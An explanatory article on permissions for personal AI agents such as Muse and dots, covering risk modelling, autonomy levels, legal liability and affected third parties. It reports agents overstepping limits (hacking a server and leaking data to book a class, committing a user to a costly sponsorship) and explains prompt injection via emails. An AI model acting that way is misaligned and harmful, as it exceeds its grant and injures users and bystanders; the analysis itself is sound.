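# Permission design for personal AI agents whose actions affect other people

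## What a personal agent is and how it gets permission to act

A personal agent is an AI system that uses software to act on behalf of one person, often while that person is away. It reads the person's messages, calendar and accounts, and it can write emails, fill in forms, make bookings and buy things in the person's name. Permission design means deciding which of those actions the agent may take alone, which it must ask about first and which it may not take at all. Many of the actions affect other people, such as a friend who gets an invitation or a buyer who gets an offer, and those people may never have used the product.

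### From chatbot to agent

A chatbot such as the standard version of ChatGPT responds to a prompt with text, which affects the world only if the user acts on it. Personal agents use the same large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text how to continue and answer it. Agents differ from chatbots because they run in a loop, according to an Associated Press story that KSL carried in October 2026. The model receives the goal and a record of what has happened so far, and it produces a next step. Ordinary software carries out that step in a browser or through a connected app and adds the result to the record. Then the model produces another step. The loop can repeat many times without input from the user, and an incoming email or a scheduled time can start it again.

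Two companies brought such agents to consumers in September 2026. Meta's product, Muse, runs on a virtual machine, a simulated computer in a data centre that keeps working when the user closes the app. Meta says Muse can send email, book travel, fill out forms and negotiate on the user's behalf, and promises that it will check with the user before sending an email or making a purchase (*Introducing Muse*, 2026). Users write to it in its own app or in WhatsApp. Muse can connect to email, calendar, payment, health, shopping and smart-home apps, and the basic version is free, according to a Reuters report in Khaleej Times (*Meta launches AI agent 'Muse' that can access other apps*, 2026). If Meta hasn't built a connection to a service, Muse can write one itself, provided the service offers a programming interface (Sheasha, *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, 2026). The market-research firm Sensor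 Tower estimated that Muse was downloaded about 2.8 million times in its first two weeks.

OpenAI calls its product dots, and its launch post of 29 September 2026, *Introducing dots*, describes them as "always-on agents built to handle everything". Each dot has its own cloud computer and browser and can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s Dots explained*. When a dot has no task, it searches the connected apps for something useful to do, which OpenAI calls proactive research. In an example from Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just launched Dots*, an early tester's dot found that he had forgotten to invoice a publication, prepared the invoice, and sent it once he approved. At first OpenAI offered dots mainly on its more expensive plans. On 2 December it extended them to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide (*Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*).

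Meta released Muse on 8 September, though some accounts give the date as 22 September. Sheasha, a vice-president at Meta, wrote "Today we launched Muse" in a post on 8 September, and ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026) gives the same date. The later date probably refers to Meta's Connect conference, which Engadget's *Don't let the adorable AI agents fool you* places in late September and treats as the public's introduction to Muse. This explanation rests only on the timing, but even if it is wrong, people in the United States had been using the agent for about two weeks by 22 September.

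### One message, step by step

In a hypothetical example, Nora wants to have dinner with her friend Paul and leaves her agent to arrange it. Products differ in the details, but permission follows much the same sequence in all of them.

It starts some weeks earlier, when Nora connects her email account. The email service shows her a consent page, she agrees, and the service issues an access token, a string of characters that the agent's software presents with each request in place of her password. Most large services use a common standard called OAuth 2.0 for this. Every token has a scope, which is the list of operations the service will accept it for. Muse users, for instance, choose whether the agent can only read their mail or can also send it. Nora lets the agent read and send her email, but only read her calendar. She could prevent the whole affair by withholding permission to send. She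 usually cannot grant that permission for Paul alone, because a token that covers sending normally covers sending anything to anyone.

On Monday Nora types, "Find an evening next week for dinner with Paul and ask him." At this point, the request will be stopped only if she changes her mind or if the provider has trained the model to decline requests of this kind. The model is unlikely to decline a request to arrange dinner.

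The agent now makes a plan. It sees that Thursday is free in the calendar and finds an email from last spring in which Paul mentioned that he had given up meat. (Meta advertises this use of Muse, which stores friends' dietary restrictions and checks them before it sends invitations.) The agent decides to propose a vegetarian restaurant on Thursday at 7:30. Muse displays a record of what it has done and what it plans to do, so Nora could step in if she happened to be looking. The agent could also stop and ask her a question, for example if her contacts include two Pauls.

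A language model produces only text, so it acts by writing a tool call, a short piece of text in a fixed format that names an operation ("send email") and fills in the recipient, subject and wording. The agent's software reads the call and compares it with the rules in force before doing anything. Meta and OpenAI each run a separate automatic check at about this point, called Sentinel and auto-review respectively, that can hold up the call.

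Nora may then get a request on her phone to approve the draft. She can agree, refuse or change the wording, and the message waits until she answers. Muse lets her choose "allow one time" or "allow always". If she chose "allow always" for a different message last month, no request appears for this one, because she gave her approval before it was written.

The software now sends the token and the message to the email service. The service checks that the token is still valid and that its scope includes sending, and it refuses the request if Nora has since disconnected the agent. Otherwise, it sends the message from her address, under her name. Once the message reaches Paul's inbox, neither Nora nor the agent can be sure of recalling it.

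Paul reads the message. Unless it carries a notice, he can't tell that software wrote it. He answers, "Thursday works. And send me Lena's new number while you're at it." He could have declined or ignored the invitation, but this was his first chance to stop anything. The agent had already read his old messages, used what it found there and written to him. His answer is added to the record, and the loop repeats.

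### The terms, applied to the dinner

Nora is the agent's user, the person it acts for and who grants its access. She is also its principal, which means anyone whose instructions the agent should follow. A personal agent normally has just one principal. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) defines the word a little more widely, to include a user whose objectives, authority or resources the assistant represents or acts upon. Nora fits both definitions.

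Paul is a third party, meaning someone who is affected by the agent's actions but is not its principal. Lena becomes one too if the agent passes on her number, even though nobody has written to her and she may never find out. Chen and colleagues use "non-users" for people who do not operate the assistant but whose information enters it or who encounter its outputs. The two groups overlap heavily but are not identical. For example, a dinner guest who talks to the agent through a speaker in Nora's kitchen is using it, but he is still a third party as long as the agent should take its orders from Nora.

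Paul's reply asked Nora for Lena's number. The agent can properly report that request to her. If it looks up the number and sends it because Paul asked for it in an email, it has followed someone who is not its principal. In that case, Paul's request has worked as a prompt injection, which is text the agent reads and wrongly treats as an instruction. Most writing on prompt injection concerns people who mean harm, such as an attacker who plants a similar sentence in an email or a web page. Paul meant no harm, but the mechanism is the same. The model receives Nora's request and Paul's reply as text in a single record and has to work out which carries authority.

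An agent's autonomy is how much its design lets it do without the user's involvement. With little autonomy, Nora's agent drafts the invitation and she sends it. With more, it sends the invitation after she approves, or sends it and tells her later. With still more, it finds that she and Paul have not met since June and writes to him without being asked. Researchers have sorted such differences into levels. The designer and the user choose how much autonomy an agent has, so an agent built on a very capable model can have hardly any.

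An agent's reach is the set of data, services and people it can read from or act on. Nora's agent can reach her calendar and her mailbox, including whatever other people have sent her over the years. Because it can send email, it can also reach anyone with an email address. Designers can set autonomy and reach separately. For example, OpenAI gives a dot narrower reach during proactive research, its most self-directed mode. The dot acts without a request from the user, but it can only read connected apps, not send messages or change anything in them.

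A permission is a rule or grant that allows the agent a class of actions. The scope of Nora's email token is one example. Another is a setting like the Custom Rules in OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), which let users decide what a dot may do independently, what needs their approval and what it may not do. A standing permission, such as "allow always", covers future actions without the agent having to ask again. An approval covers only one particular action, which a person agrees to before the agent carries it out. The two are easy to confuse because both begin with a tap on the same screen. Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot* suggests a rule that explicitly separates them, in which the user approves the exact wording and recipients of each message, and approval of one message gives no permission for later ones.

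### What the agent can do, what it may do, and what the user meant

People tend to confuse whether an agent can take an action, whether it has permission to, and whether the user meant it to. The table compares these three questions for the dinner, assuming that Nora has given standing permission for messages to people in her contacts and that everything else she has connected requires her approval.

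| Action | Can the agent do it? | Does it have permission? | Did Nora mean it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask Paul whether Thursday suits him | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tell Paul that Wednesday is out because Nora has a hospital appointment | Yes | Yes | No |
| Email a restaurant outside her contacts to reserve a table | Yes | Only with her approval | Probably, once Paul has agreed |
| Enter the dinner in Nora's calendar | No, the token covers reading only | No | Yes |

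The calendar service enforces the scope of the agent's token, so the agent cannot use that connection to do anything the scope doesn't cover. A rule about restaurants is part of the agent's own software, and the agent is still technically able to break it. How reliably the agent follows such a rule depends on how the designer enforces it.

People can also disagree about whether a user has granted a permission. Jason Aten, a columnist for *Inc.*, reported that the Muse app on his Mac had read his text messages although he had never given it access. In the account KSL carried, a Meta spokesman replied that Muse can do this only after users turn on both the Mac's "Full Disk Access" setting and Muse's own connector for messages. Aten argued that the design was at fault even if he had clicked something without realizing it.

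The hospital appointment is different because the permission is clear. Nora allowed messages to her contacts, and Paul is a contact, but no rule she agreed to mentions her health. Engadget reports a similar case in which a Muse user selling goods on Facebook Marketplace had ticked "allow always" but expected the agent to check with him before it gave out his address. Tom's Guide makes the same distinction for spending, saying that a $100 budget for a coffee maker caps the price but does not authorise the purchase.

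The question about meaning is the hardest of the three to answer, partly because the user may have had no view. It never occurred to Nora that the agent might mention the hospital, so she never decided whether it should.

### The single-user assumption

All these arrangements assume that the user owns the data and can therefore give the agent access to it, that her approval is enough because she holds the authority, and that she is the right person to weigh the consequences because she bears them. Chen and colleagues call the parts about information and authority the "single-user assumption" and trace how it is built into the models. The standard format for passing a conversation to a language model typically has a single "user" role for human input. Training then rewards responses that suit that user, and it commonly reduces people's preferences to one score, without separately representing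 several people who want different things.

Their paper reviews 58 studies, selected from 3,470 screened records, of assistants that began with one user and came to involve other people. It includes only studies that traced a specific risk to the involvement of those other people. The review can therefore document ways in which the assumption fails, but it does not estimate how often that happens in ordinary use.

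The dinner message is about as harmless as an agent's actions get, yet the assumption fails on all three counts. The first is the data. Nora had every right to read in her mailbox that Paul had given up meat, but Paul wrote that to her, not to her agent. Veronica Rivera, a privacy researcher at Georgia Tech, told the Associated Press that when an agent reads your inbox, "it's also reading what your friends and family sent you", whether or not they agreed.

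Authority is also divided between people. Nora can have her agent propose Thursday, but she cannot commit Paul to it, and she cannot give the agent authority she doesn't have. If she and Paul shared a calendar that the agent could edit, the software would accept an entry marked "dinner, confirmed" with only Nora's approval, because the token records only that she granted access. Chen and colleagues also describe the reverse confusion, in which an assistant treats a third party's speech as the user's own input. An agent that sent Lena's number at Paul's request would be making that mistake.

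Suppose Paul turns down another invitation and finds a babysitter for Thursday. On Wednesday a late meeting appears in Nora's calendar, and her agent writes to him again to propose Friday. Nora approves the change with one tap, or does nothing if the agent has standing permission, while Paul has to rearrange his week.

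## Estimating how the user's risk grows with autonomy and reach

If Nora's agent proposes the wrong evening to Paul, she loses a few minutes and feels slightly foolish. It could also pay a bill twice or agree to a contract she can't afford. Whoever sets the agent's permissions needs a rough estimate of how much harm such mistakes will do her, and of how that harm changes when she stops approving each action or connects another account.

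### A simple model of the loss

Expected loss is the average loss over many weeks of similar use. In its simplest form:

expected loss = number of actions × chance of error × chance that nobody catches the error × loss per uncaught error

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose the agent takes 200 actions a week and gets 0.5% of them wrong, an average of one error a week. Nora reviews every action beforehand and catches 80% of the errors. Each error she misses costs her $50 on average. Her expected loss is 200 × 0.005 × 0.2 × $50, or $10 a week. Without review, it would be $50 a week.

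Nora may care more about how often a week goes wrong at all. With review, each action has a 0.1% chance of being an error that she misses. If the actions are independent, the chance of at least one uncaught error in a week of 200 actions is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. Without review, it is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. Removing review therefore multiplies the expected loss by five but the chance of a bad week by only three and a half, because many of the weeks without review contain two or more errors. Even with review, her chance of at least one uncaught error over four weeks is 55%.

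The cost of an error can vary widely between actions even when the average is $50. Suppose 180 of the 200 actions are routine and an error in one costs $5, while the other 20 are payments and commitments in which an error costs $455. The average is still $50, but knowing the breakdown lets Nora choose which actions to review.

| What Nora reviews | Requests per week | Expected loss per week |
|---|---|---|
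| Every action | 200 | $10.00 |
| Only the 20 costly actions | 20 | $13.60 |
| Nothing | 0 | $50.00 |

At 20 seconds per request, full review takes her about 67 minutes a week. Reviewing only the costly actions takes less than seven minutes and gives her 91% of the benefit. The saving depends on whether the software can tell in advance which actions are costly.

### How autonomy and reach change the numbers

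Autonomy removes checks, so errors are more likely to go uncaught. Suppose the provider's automatic check misses 30% of errors and Nora misses 20% of those that reach her, so 6% get through. If she taps "allow always", she no longer checks, and 30% get through.

Errors also accumulate over a run. At an error rate of 0.5% per step, about 10% of 20-step runs and 39% of 100-step runs contain at least one error, and later steps can build on it. If the agent picks the wrong Paul from Nora's contacts, it will read the wrong Paul's old emails, find a restaurant to suit him and send him a well-written invitation. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) lists such cascading errors among the risks of agents that work in many steps. An agent can sometimes recover, for example when a booking page rejects an impossible date, but it gets no such error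 message when it invites the wrong friend.

According to *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an article by the law firm Dickinson Wright, some agents run in the background for hours without anyone watching. One common measure of an agent's ability is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. This is not the time a user can safely leave an agent alone. If an agent scores eight hours, again an illustrative figure, and its chance of failure stays constant throughout a task, it will complete 90% of tasks that take a person 73 minutes, but 99% only of those that take about seven minutes. The measure also counts failures rather than losses. An agent that gives up on a restaurant booking has failed but done Nora almost no harm. If it completes the booking but mentions her hospital appointment along the way, a test of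 task completion may well record a success.

Greater reach raises the possible loss, partly because one kind of access can lead to another. Many services email a reset link to anyone who reports a forgotten password. An agent with a browser and read-only access to Nora's mailbox could therefore get into accounts she never connected, unless those accounts require a second proof of identity.

The agent can also carry information from one connected service to another. With k services, there are k(k−1) ordered pairs of a service the agent reads from and another it acts on, so three services make 6 pairs and ten make 90. The order matters because copying from a medical record into an email is different from copying an email into a medical record. Most pairs are harmless, and the count ignores longer chains, so the pairs are more useful as a list of routes to check than as a measure of risk. Limiting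 eight of the ten services to read-only access cuts the list from 90 pairs to 18.

An agent with more reach also reads more text from strangers, any of which may contain a prompt injection. Suppose one item in 10,000 contains an instruction that the agent would follow. An agent that reads 500 items a week has a 5% chance of following one in any week and a 93% chance over a year. Mitchell and colleagues describe how an attacker who gets confidential information out of an agent can use it to harm the user's reputation or finances and to find more people to attack.

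Autonomy usually delays discovery as well. If Nora approves each action, she can see an error before it takes effect. With a daily summary she sees it that evening, and without one she may hear of it only when somebody complains. By then the free cancellation period may have ended. A repeated mistake also affects more people the longer it goes unnoticed. An agent that wrongly gives her home address to three buyers a day has told three people after one day and 42 after two weeks.

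Finally, the agent acts in Nora's name, so other people hold her to what it says. She may have to apologise, honour a promise she never made, or pay compensation.

The four terms in the model multiply, so if autonomy and reach together raise each term by 50%, the expected loss increases about fivefold.

### Where independence fails

The 18% and 63% figures hold only if each action's outcome is independent of the others. But an agent that has misunderstood a rule will probably break it every time the rule applies. Suppose Nora's agent still averages one error a week without review, but makes its errors in batches of ten, about one batch every ten weeks. Her chance of a bad week falls from 63% to about 10%, but a bad week now costs her around $500. Her expected loss is still $50 a week, because it depends on the average number of errors and not on whether they are linked. A designer who tracked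 only how often bad weeks occurred would prefer this agent, although a single $500 loss may be much harder for Nora to absorb than ten separate $50 losses.

The expected loss itself is also wrong if the chance of catching an error depends on its cost. Suppose half the errors cost $10 and half cost $90, and Nora catches 95% of the $10 errors but only 65% of the $90 ones. Her average catch rate is still 80% and the average error still costs $50, so the formula gives $10 a week under review, but the true figure is $16. This is a realistic worry because an unwise contract clause is harder to spot in a draft than a wrong date.

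The catch rate may also fall as the number of requests grows, because people get tired of reading them. If the automatic check and Nora both tend to pass polite, plausible messages, they will jointly miss more than the 6% calculated above. An attacker who knows which actions go through without approval will also aim for those, so not all errors will be random.

The dollar totals are therefore not very reliable. The model is more useful for comparing two designs, as long as the designer also looks at the worst plausible week and checks whether the ranking stays the same under different assumptions.

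### The case against full autonomy

Mitchell and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face go further and argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents. Their scale has five levels, defined by how much of a program the AI model controls.

| Their term | What the model controls | What people still control |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | Everything |
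| Router | Which of the prepared paths the program takes | How each function works |
| Tool call | How functions run, including which tool and what details to give it | What functions the program carries out |
| Multi-step agent | Which functions to run, when and how, and whether to continue | What functions exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | Everything, including the writing and running of new code | Nothing |

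The paper then examines how 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and efficiency, fare as the level of autonomy rises, and it finds three patterns. Inherent risks come from the underlying model and are present at every level, as when a language model produces a false statement that looks correct. In countervailing relationships, more autonomy brings both benefits and risks. For instance, an agent that needs less guidance can assist its user more, but it can also encourage over-reliance or replace a paid worker. Amplified risks are existing weaknesses that autonomy makes worse, and the paper places privacy, safety and security in this group. A value can show more than one pattern. For example, inaccuracy is inherent in the model, but it does more harm when the model's output selects a tool than when it only appears on a screen.

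The paper's central claim is that risks to people increase with the control they give up. It defines full autonomy as the ability to write and execute code beyond predefined constraints. Developers of such a system cannot list in advance everything it might do, so their guardrails may not cover what it creates. The paper finds no clear benefit that would justify this, and suggests that systems that keep some human control offer a better balance of benefit and risk. It cites a 1980 incident in which American computers falsely showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and discovered the mistake.

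These claims are based on a reading of earlier research, product marketing, industry surveys, case studies and news reports. That is enough to identify plausible harms, but the paper doesn't measure how often agents at each level cause them.

It also answers only two opposing views. One is that most writing about agents doesn't distinguish levels. The other is that full autonomy is worth pursuing, because it could help explain human intelligence or because artificial general intelligence would require it. For a personal agent, a more pressing objection is that risk depends on access and safeguards as well as autonomy. An agent that writes any code on an isolated computer, with no accounts and no internet connection, can do Nora little harm. A system two levels lower, which makes a single tool call, could empty her bank account if the tool is a bank transfer.

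The scale doesn't record which accounts an agent can reach or whether a person approves its actions. This makes Muse hard to place. Its ability to write its own connections resembles the top level, but the promised checks before emails and purchases do not. Mitchell and colleagues recognise part of the problem. They use the drained bank account as an example and note that at the first four levels developers can limit the damage, for instance by blocking communication with third parties.

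Their central claim is convincing in a narrower form: if access and safeguards stay the same, more autonomy means more risk. Autonomy and access tend to rise together, because an agent that works alone is not much use without accounts to work on. But a designer who cannot reduce autonomy without ruining the product can still reduce the agent's reach.

The missile story also supports human review less than it seems to, because the people who found the mistake could compare several warning systems. When Nora reviews a message on her phone, she often has only the draft.

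### What users feel and what they miss

*Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how people respond when an agent speaks for them. The study assigned 450 people in the United States to nine conditions, with 50 in each. Participants supplied real information about themselves, including three things they would not want the others in the conversation to know. An agent then represented them in a text chat about work or a family trip, with software playing the colleagues or relatives.

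The researchers tested three levels of autonomy. With no autonomy, the participant had to approve or edit every message before it went out. With full autonomy, the agent sent everything and the participant could only watch. With what the researchers call risk-contingent autonomy, the agent sent messages by itself unless a separate model detected sensitive information, in which case the agent asked the participant first. The researchers also varied personalisation by giving the agent all of the participant's information, all of it except the private items, or none.

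When the agent knew everything, participants with the risk-contingent version reported 0.79 points less privacy concern and 0.49 points more trust than those who approved every message, both on seven-point scales. With full autonomy, concern was 0.23 points lower and trust 0.09 points lower than with no autonomy, but neither difference was statistically significant. These results don't rule out an effect of full autonomy. The standard error for concern was 0.35, so the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.9 points to a rise of about 0.5.

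The agent's access to personal information had a larger effect. Among people who approved every message, withholding the private items lowered concern by 1.39 points, and withholding all personal information lowered it by 2.07. The risk-contingent version seems to reassure people mainly when the agent has private information it could leak. Adding up the published coefficients gives an effect on concern of almost zero (−0.06) when the agent lacks the private items, and an increase of about one point when it has no information about the user.

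The measurements so far are of feelings, but the researchers also examined the messages to assess the actual risk. They had made sure that every participant whose agent knew everything would encounter at least one disclosure of an item the participant had marked as private, so the study can't show how often agents leak in ordinary use, but it does show how often people notice. Of these 150 participants, 56 (37%) said afterwards that the messages had contained nothing sensitive. The share who noticed was 68% with risk-contingent autonomy, 62% with no autonomy and 58% with full autonomy. Zhang and colleagues treat the 68% as an improvement, but it means 34 people out of 50 instead of 31, a gap that chance could easily produce.

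The comparison between approving and watching shows that perceived risk is a poor guide to actual risk. Of the 50 people who approved every message from an agent that knew everything, 30 noticed sensitive content and removed at least one item. The 50 who could only watch could not remove anything, so they were clearly more exposed, yet both groups reported similar levels of concern.

Given these results, an 80% catch rate also looks optimistic. If Nora catches 60%, her expected loss in the first example doubles to $20 a week, and her chance of at least one uncaught error rises from 18% to 33%. The experiment gives only a rough substitute for her catch rate, because it counted people who removed something, some of whom may have left other private items in. The participants also knew they were in a simulated chat, where a leak had no consequences.

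Across the whole experiment, the automatic detector missed 61 of the 377 messages that human annotators marked as leaks (about 16%) and raised only three false alarms. The risk-contingent agent sends any leak that the detector misses without asking the user.

### When the user has to answer for the agent

Some of Nora's losses would come from other people's claims against her. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) discusses a case that the *New York Times* reported in March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to a corporate sponsorship for 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman said he couldn't pay. The organisers threatened to bar him from the event, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend, so the threat cost him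 money whether or not a court would have enforced the agreement.

It is less clear whether such an agreement binds the user. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes two main ways in which agency law allows an agent to bind the principal, the person they act for. Under actual authority, the principal has expressly or implicitly given the agent the power to act. Under ostensible authority, the principal's words or conduct have led a third party to believe that the agent has this power, and the third party has reasonably relied on that belief. An AI system doesn't fit these rules exactly because, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out, it is not a legal person and cannot consent to act for anyone. But the facts can look much the same when somebody has configured the system, given it credentials and presented it to others.

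The question is unsettled in the United States. Mondaq's *Agentic AI Part II* expects courts to start from agency law and suggests that a user's settings or permission toggles might be evidence of express authority. Repeatedly letting the agent do something might show implied authority. A user who knowingly keeps the benefit of an unauthorised deal may be treated as having approved it afterwards. If courts follow this reasoning, "allow always" could count against Nora in a dispute over a message she never saw.

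*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) sets out the American rules on when a principal is liable for harm caused by a human agent, without claiming that they apply directly to software. The principal is liable for harm the agent wrongfully causes while acting within actual authority, or through conduct the principal later ratifies. The principal is also liable for foreseeable harm that results from the principal's own negligence in selecting, training, supervising or otherwise controlling the agent. Kolt doubts that foreseeability is a suitable limit when an AI agent's behaviour is so hard to predict. For Britain, *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) suggests that a user who tells an agent to send an email might be responsible if the email is defamatory, because the user can foresee that the agent will write and send one.

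Under some legal reasoning, the user's liability can fall as the agent's autonomy rises. A person who controls how a worker does a job is usually liable for the worker's mistakes, while someone who hires an independent contractor and specifies only the result usually is not. Yao applies this comparison to the Davos case. Heyneman asked for access to the event and had no part in choosing the sponsorship, so Yao would place the liability mainly with whoever built or supplied an agent that could make such a commitment without a spending cap or a confirmation step. But Heyneman might share the fault if he had knowingly given the agent blanket authority to sign contracts or make payments. Yao also doubts that blanket permission would excuse a provider. He thinks a setting such as "send replies autonomously" should not cover inventing defamatory claims about a third party unless the system gave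 specific warnings, limited the permission or checked again first.

Kolt warns that if autonomy reduced liability, people could avoid responsibility by choosing not to control their agents. He would instead consider who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it. For most consumer products, this would put more of the burden on the provider than on someone like Nora, although she controls some of the relevant settings.

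California's AB 316 bars any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, as the text published by the Emerging Technology Observatory shows. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. The word "used" appears broad enough to include an individual with a personal agent, but the law doesn't make that person automatically liable. Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* explains that the injured party must still prove causation and foreseeability, and that defendants can argue that somebody else was at fault.

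Two chatbot cases give some indication of how courts and tribunals assign responsibility. In *Mata v. Avianca*, which Yao also discusses, an American court found in 2023 that lawyers had abandoned their duty to check when they filed invented cases from ChatGPT and kept defending them. A Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own words, according to The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?*. Both decisions concerned professionals or businesses, and in both a person read the output before acting on it. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) argues that courts can readily hold users responsible when users have this much control, but that agents weaken the link between a particular action and a human decision.

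The Business Times summarises a harder example from a discussion paper that a Singapore working group published in May 2026. A user asks her assistant to sign her up for a class at midnight. The server with her data is down for maintenance, so the agent hacks into it and leaks other people's personal information. Its reasoning record shows that it would normally have asked her, but it decided that she was asleep and the class might fill up. She gave an ordinary instruction, and it is hard to say what she should have foreseen. Her position would be much worse if the agent had done similar things before and she had ignored them.

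New legislation may not settle such cases soon. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive. In the United States, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced an AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026, which could make companies that build or run agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking by those agents. Dickinson Wright contrasts the bill with the updated commercial terms of a large AI provider, which make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Those terms apply to businesses, and a consumer like Nora may have accepted different ones.

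In the model, the loss per error is therefore Nora's direct loss plus whatever share of other people's losses she has to make good. If her agent's mistake costs a buyer $300 and she ends up paying a third of it, her estimate should include $100. The mistake also causes the buyer's remaining $200 loss, but a calculation of the user's risk leaves it out.

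## Finding out who else an action affects

The buyer left with a $200 loss is easy to identify because the agent dealt with him directly. The agent may also affect people it never contacts. If Nora's agent reserves the last table at a restaurant, another couple eats somewhere else, and neither they nor Nora will know that the agent was the reason. A designer has to look for such people before deciding what permission each action needs.

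### Five kinds of affected people

The five groups below are a working checklist, not a research finding, and one person can belong to several of them.

Recipients are the easiest people to identify because the agent needs their addresses. If Nora's agent emails eleven neighbours to ask whether anyone can water her plants, it saves her a few minutes, but each neighbour has to read the message and probably feels they should answer it.

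An action can affect people described in the user's data even if they receive nothing from the agent. Nora asks the agent to bring a cousin up to date on a long family email thread, and the summary mentions that Nora's brother has lost his job. He had told the people on the thread, but the cousin was not on it.

An agent that listens or watches also picks up other people nearby. If it takes notes through Nora's phone at a school meeting, it may transcribe the parents behind her quietly discussing their son's diagnosis.

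Sometimes other people share the assistant itself. Nora's partner uses her account to avoid paying for a second subscription, and he finds her question about how to tell him that she doesn't want to move house. Chen and colleagues describe research on shared accounts in which people's private questions about a disagreement were later used against them in a confrontation. Some people deleted their histories or left the shared account because they expected others to look. People who share an assistant may also give it conflicting instructions, which is a separate problem.

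The hardest people to find are those who want the same scarce thing as the user. A campsite opens its summer bookings at midnight, and Nora's agent reserves three weekends so that she can choose later. A family that logs on at breakfast finds nothing left. The agent never wrote to this family or read anything about them, so they don't appear in its record, and the designer can find them only by asking what the action uses up.

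An action can also affect people indirectly. If Paul agrees to move dinner to Friday, his Thursday babysitter loses an evening's pay. Nobody can trace every indirect effect, so a reasonable rule of thumb is to look one step beyond the people the agent affects directly, and further if the harm could be serious.

### What researchers have studied

Chen and colleagues divided the findings of their 58 studies into 118 "risk instances". Each instance is the smallest case in which they could trace a particular risk to another person's involvement. The studies had two instances each on average, and one had eight.

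The reviewed studies cover five pathways by which an assistant built for one user comes to involve other people, and some studies fall under more than one. In the most common, found in 32 studies, several people used the same assistant. In 18, the assistant dealt with other people or their agents on the user's behalf. In nine, it sensed people nearby or exposed them to its output. In six, it came across other people in the user's messages and files. In three, separate users' data came together in shared infrastructure, such as a temporary store that did not distinguish between users.

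These pathways cover the first four groups on the checklist, but not the family that wanted the campsite. This may be partly because the search terms included "bystander", "third-party" and "shared account" but nothing about competition or scarcity. People described in someone else's data also get little attention. Of the 123 cases of a person's involvement that the review records, 100 concern people who used the assistant or communicated with the user through it, and only eight concern people who merely appear in the data.

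The review also sorts the risks into five domains:

| Risk domain | What goes wrong | Instances | Supported by the study's own evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information boundaries | Information about one person reaches another, or the assistant uses it where it shouldn't | 52 | 36 |
| Authority and resources | The assistant obeys the wrong person or acts without valid permission | 21 | 18 |
| Attribution and turn-taking | The assistant confuses speakers or interrupts them | 20 | 17 |
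| Group coordination | A plan ignores somebody's needs or creates extra work for others | 17 | 15 |
| Social disruption | The assistant's presence or output damages relationships or reputations | 8 | 8 |

The table does not rank the dangers by frequency or severity. An interruption in a test conversation and a false accusation that an agent sends to someone's acquaintances each count as one instance. Several instances can come from the same experiment, and researchers may prefer risks that are easy to test. To estimate frequency, they would need to know how many actions agents took in ordinary use and how many harmed someone. They would also need to find out what happened to the people affected to judge severity.

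The evidence is also uneven. Thirty of the 58 studies were preprints, and a study's "own evidence" can be an interview or a test on invented scenarios. Information boundaries have the most instances, but 31% of those instances are supported only by argument, compared with 12% in the other four domains combined.

Researchers had implemented or tested a response to only 32 of the 118 instances. They had only proposed one for another 70, and the review records none for the remaining 16. Even a tested response may have drawbacks. For example, methods that keep an agent loyal to its user when other people pressure it can also make it refuse legitimate requests.

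The tested measures for protecting people who never chose to use an assistant mainly limit what it captures, for instance by filtering out bystanders' speech or cropping a headset's video before uploading it. Most ways to show these people that an assistant is recording, or to let them opt out, are still proposals. The review also found no tested remedy for the extra work agents create by repeatedly asking a user's colleagues for information, a problem Nora's neighbours have on a small scale.

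### What the agent can work out about the user's contacts

An agent can expose someone without repeating anything that person wrote. Suppose Nora's calendar shows that she has driven Lena to the same clinic three times. In one email Lena postpones a skiing trip until next year, and in another she asks for a restaurant with good alcohol-free drinks. Together, these details suggest a pregnancy that Lena has not announced and Nora may not have noticed. If Nora's agent tells Paul that it avoided a wine bar "because of Lena", Nora could approve the message without realising what it reveals. If the guess is wrong, the agent will have started a false rumour.

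With access to a user's messages, calendar and documents, an agent can combine scattered traces into sensitive conclusions about people the user knows. Chen and colleagues cite Minje Kim and Keeheon Lee's *Your Permission Leaks My Data* (2026) for this risk. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) explains how this can happen without an attacker. The agent's objective rewards helpfulness more than it penalises intrusion, so the agent collects as much as it can from each tool and, once it has enough fragments, draws a conclusion that no single fragment contained.

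Ordinary permissions do little to prevent this, because each read is within scope on its own. According to the survey *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), the two least protected privacy risks in agents are inference from combined sources and from information gathered over several sessions. Information-flow control is the only governance mechanism in the survey that addresses both. It tracks where data came from and restricts where that data, and anything derived from it, may go.

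An agent can hardly protect Lena unless it recognises that she is involved. *IDP-Bench* (Hussain, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability in eight openly available language models, using 97 invented scenarios about material that concerns several people, such as group photos, contact lists and shared calendars. For each one, the model read a six-sentence description and a vague instruction to share something, then answered nine questions, each in five wordings. Two other language models judged the answers.

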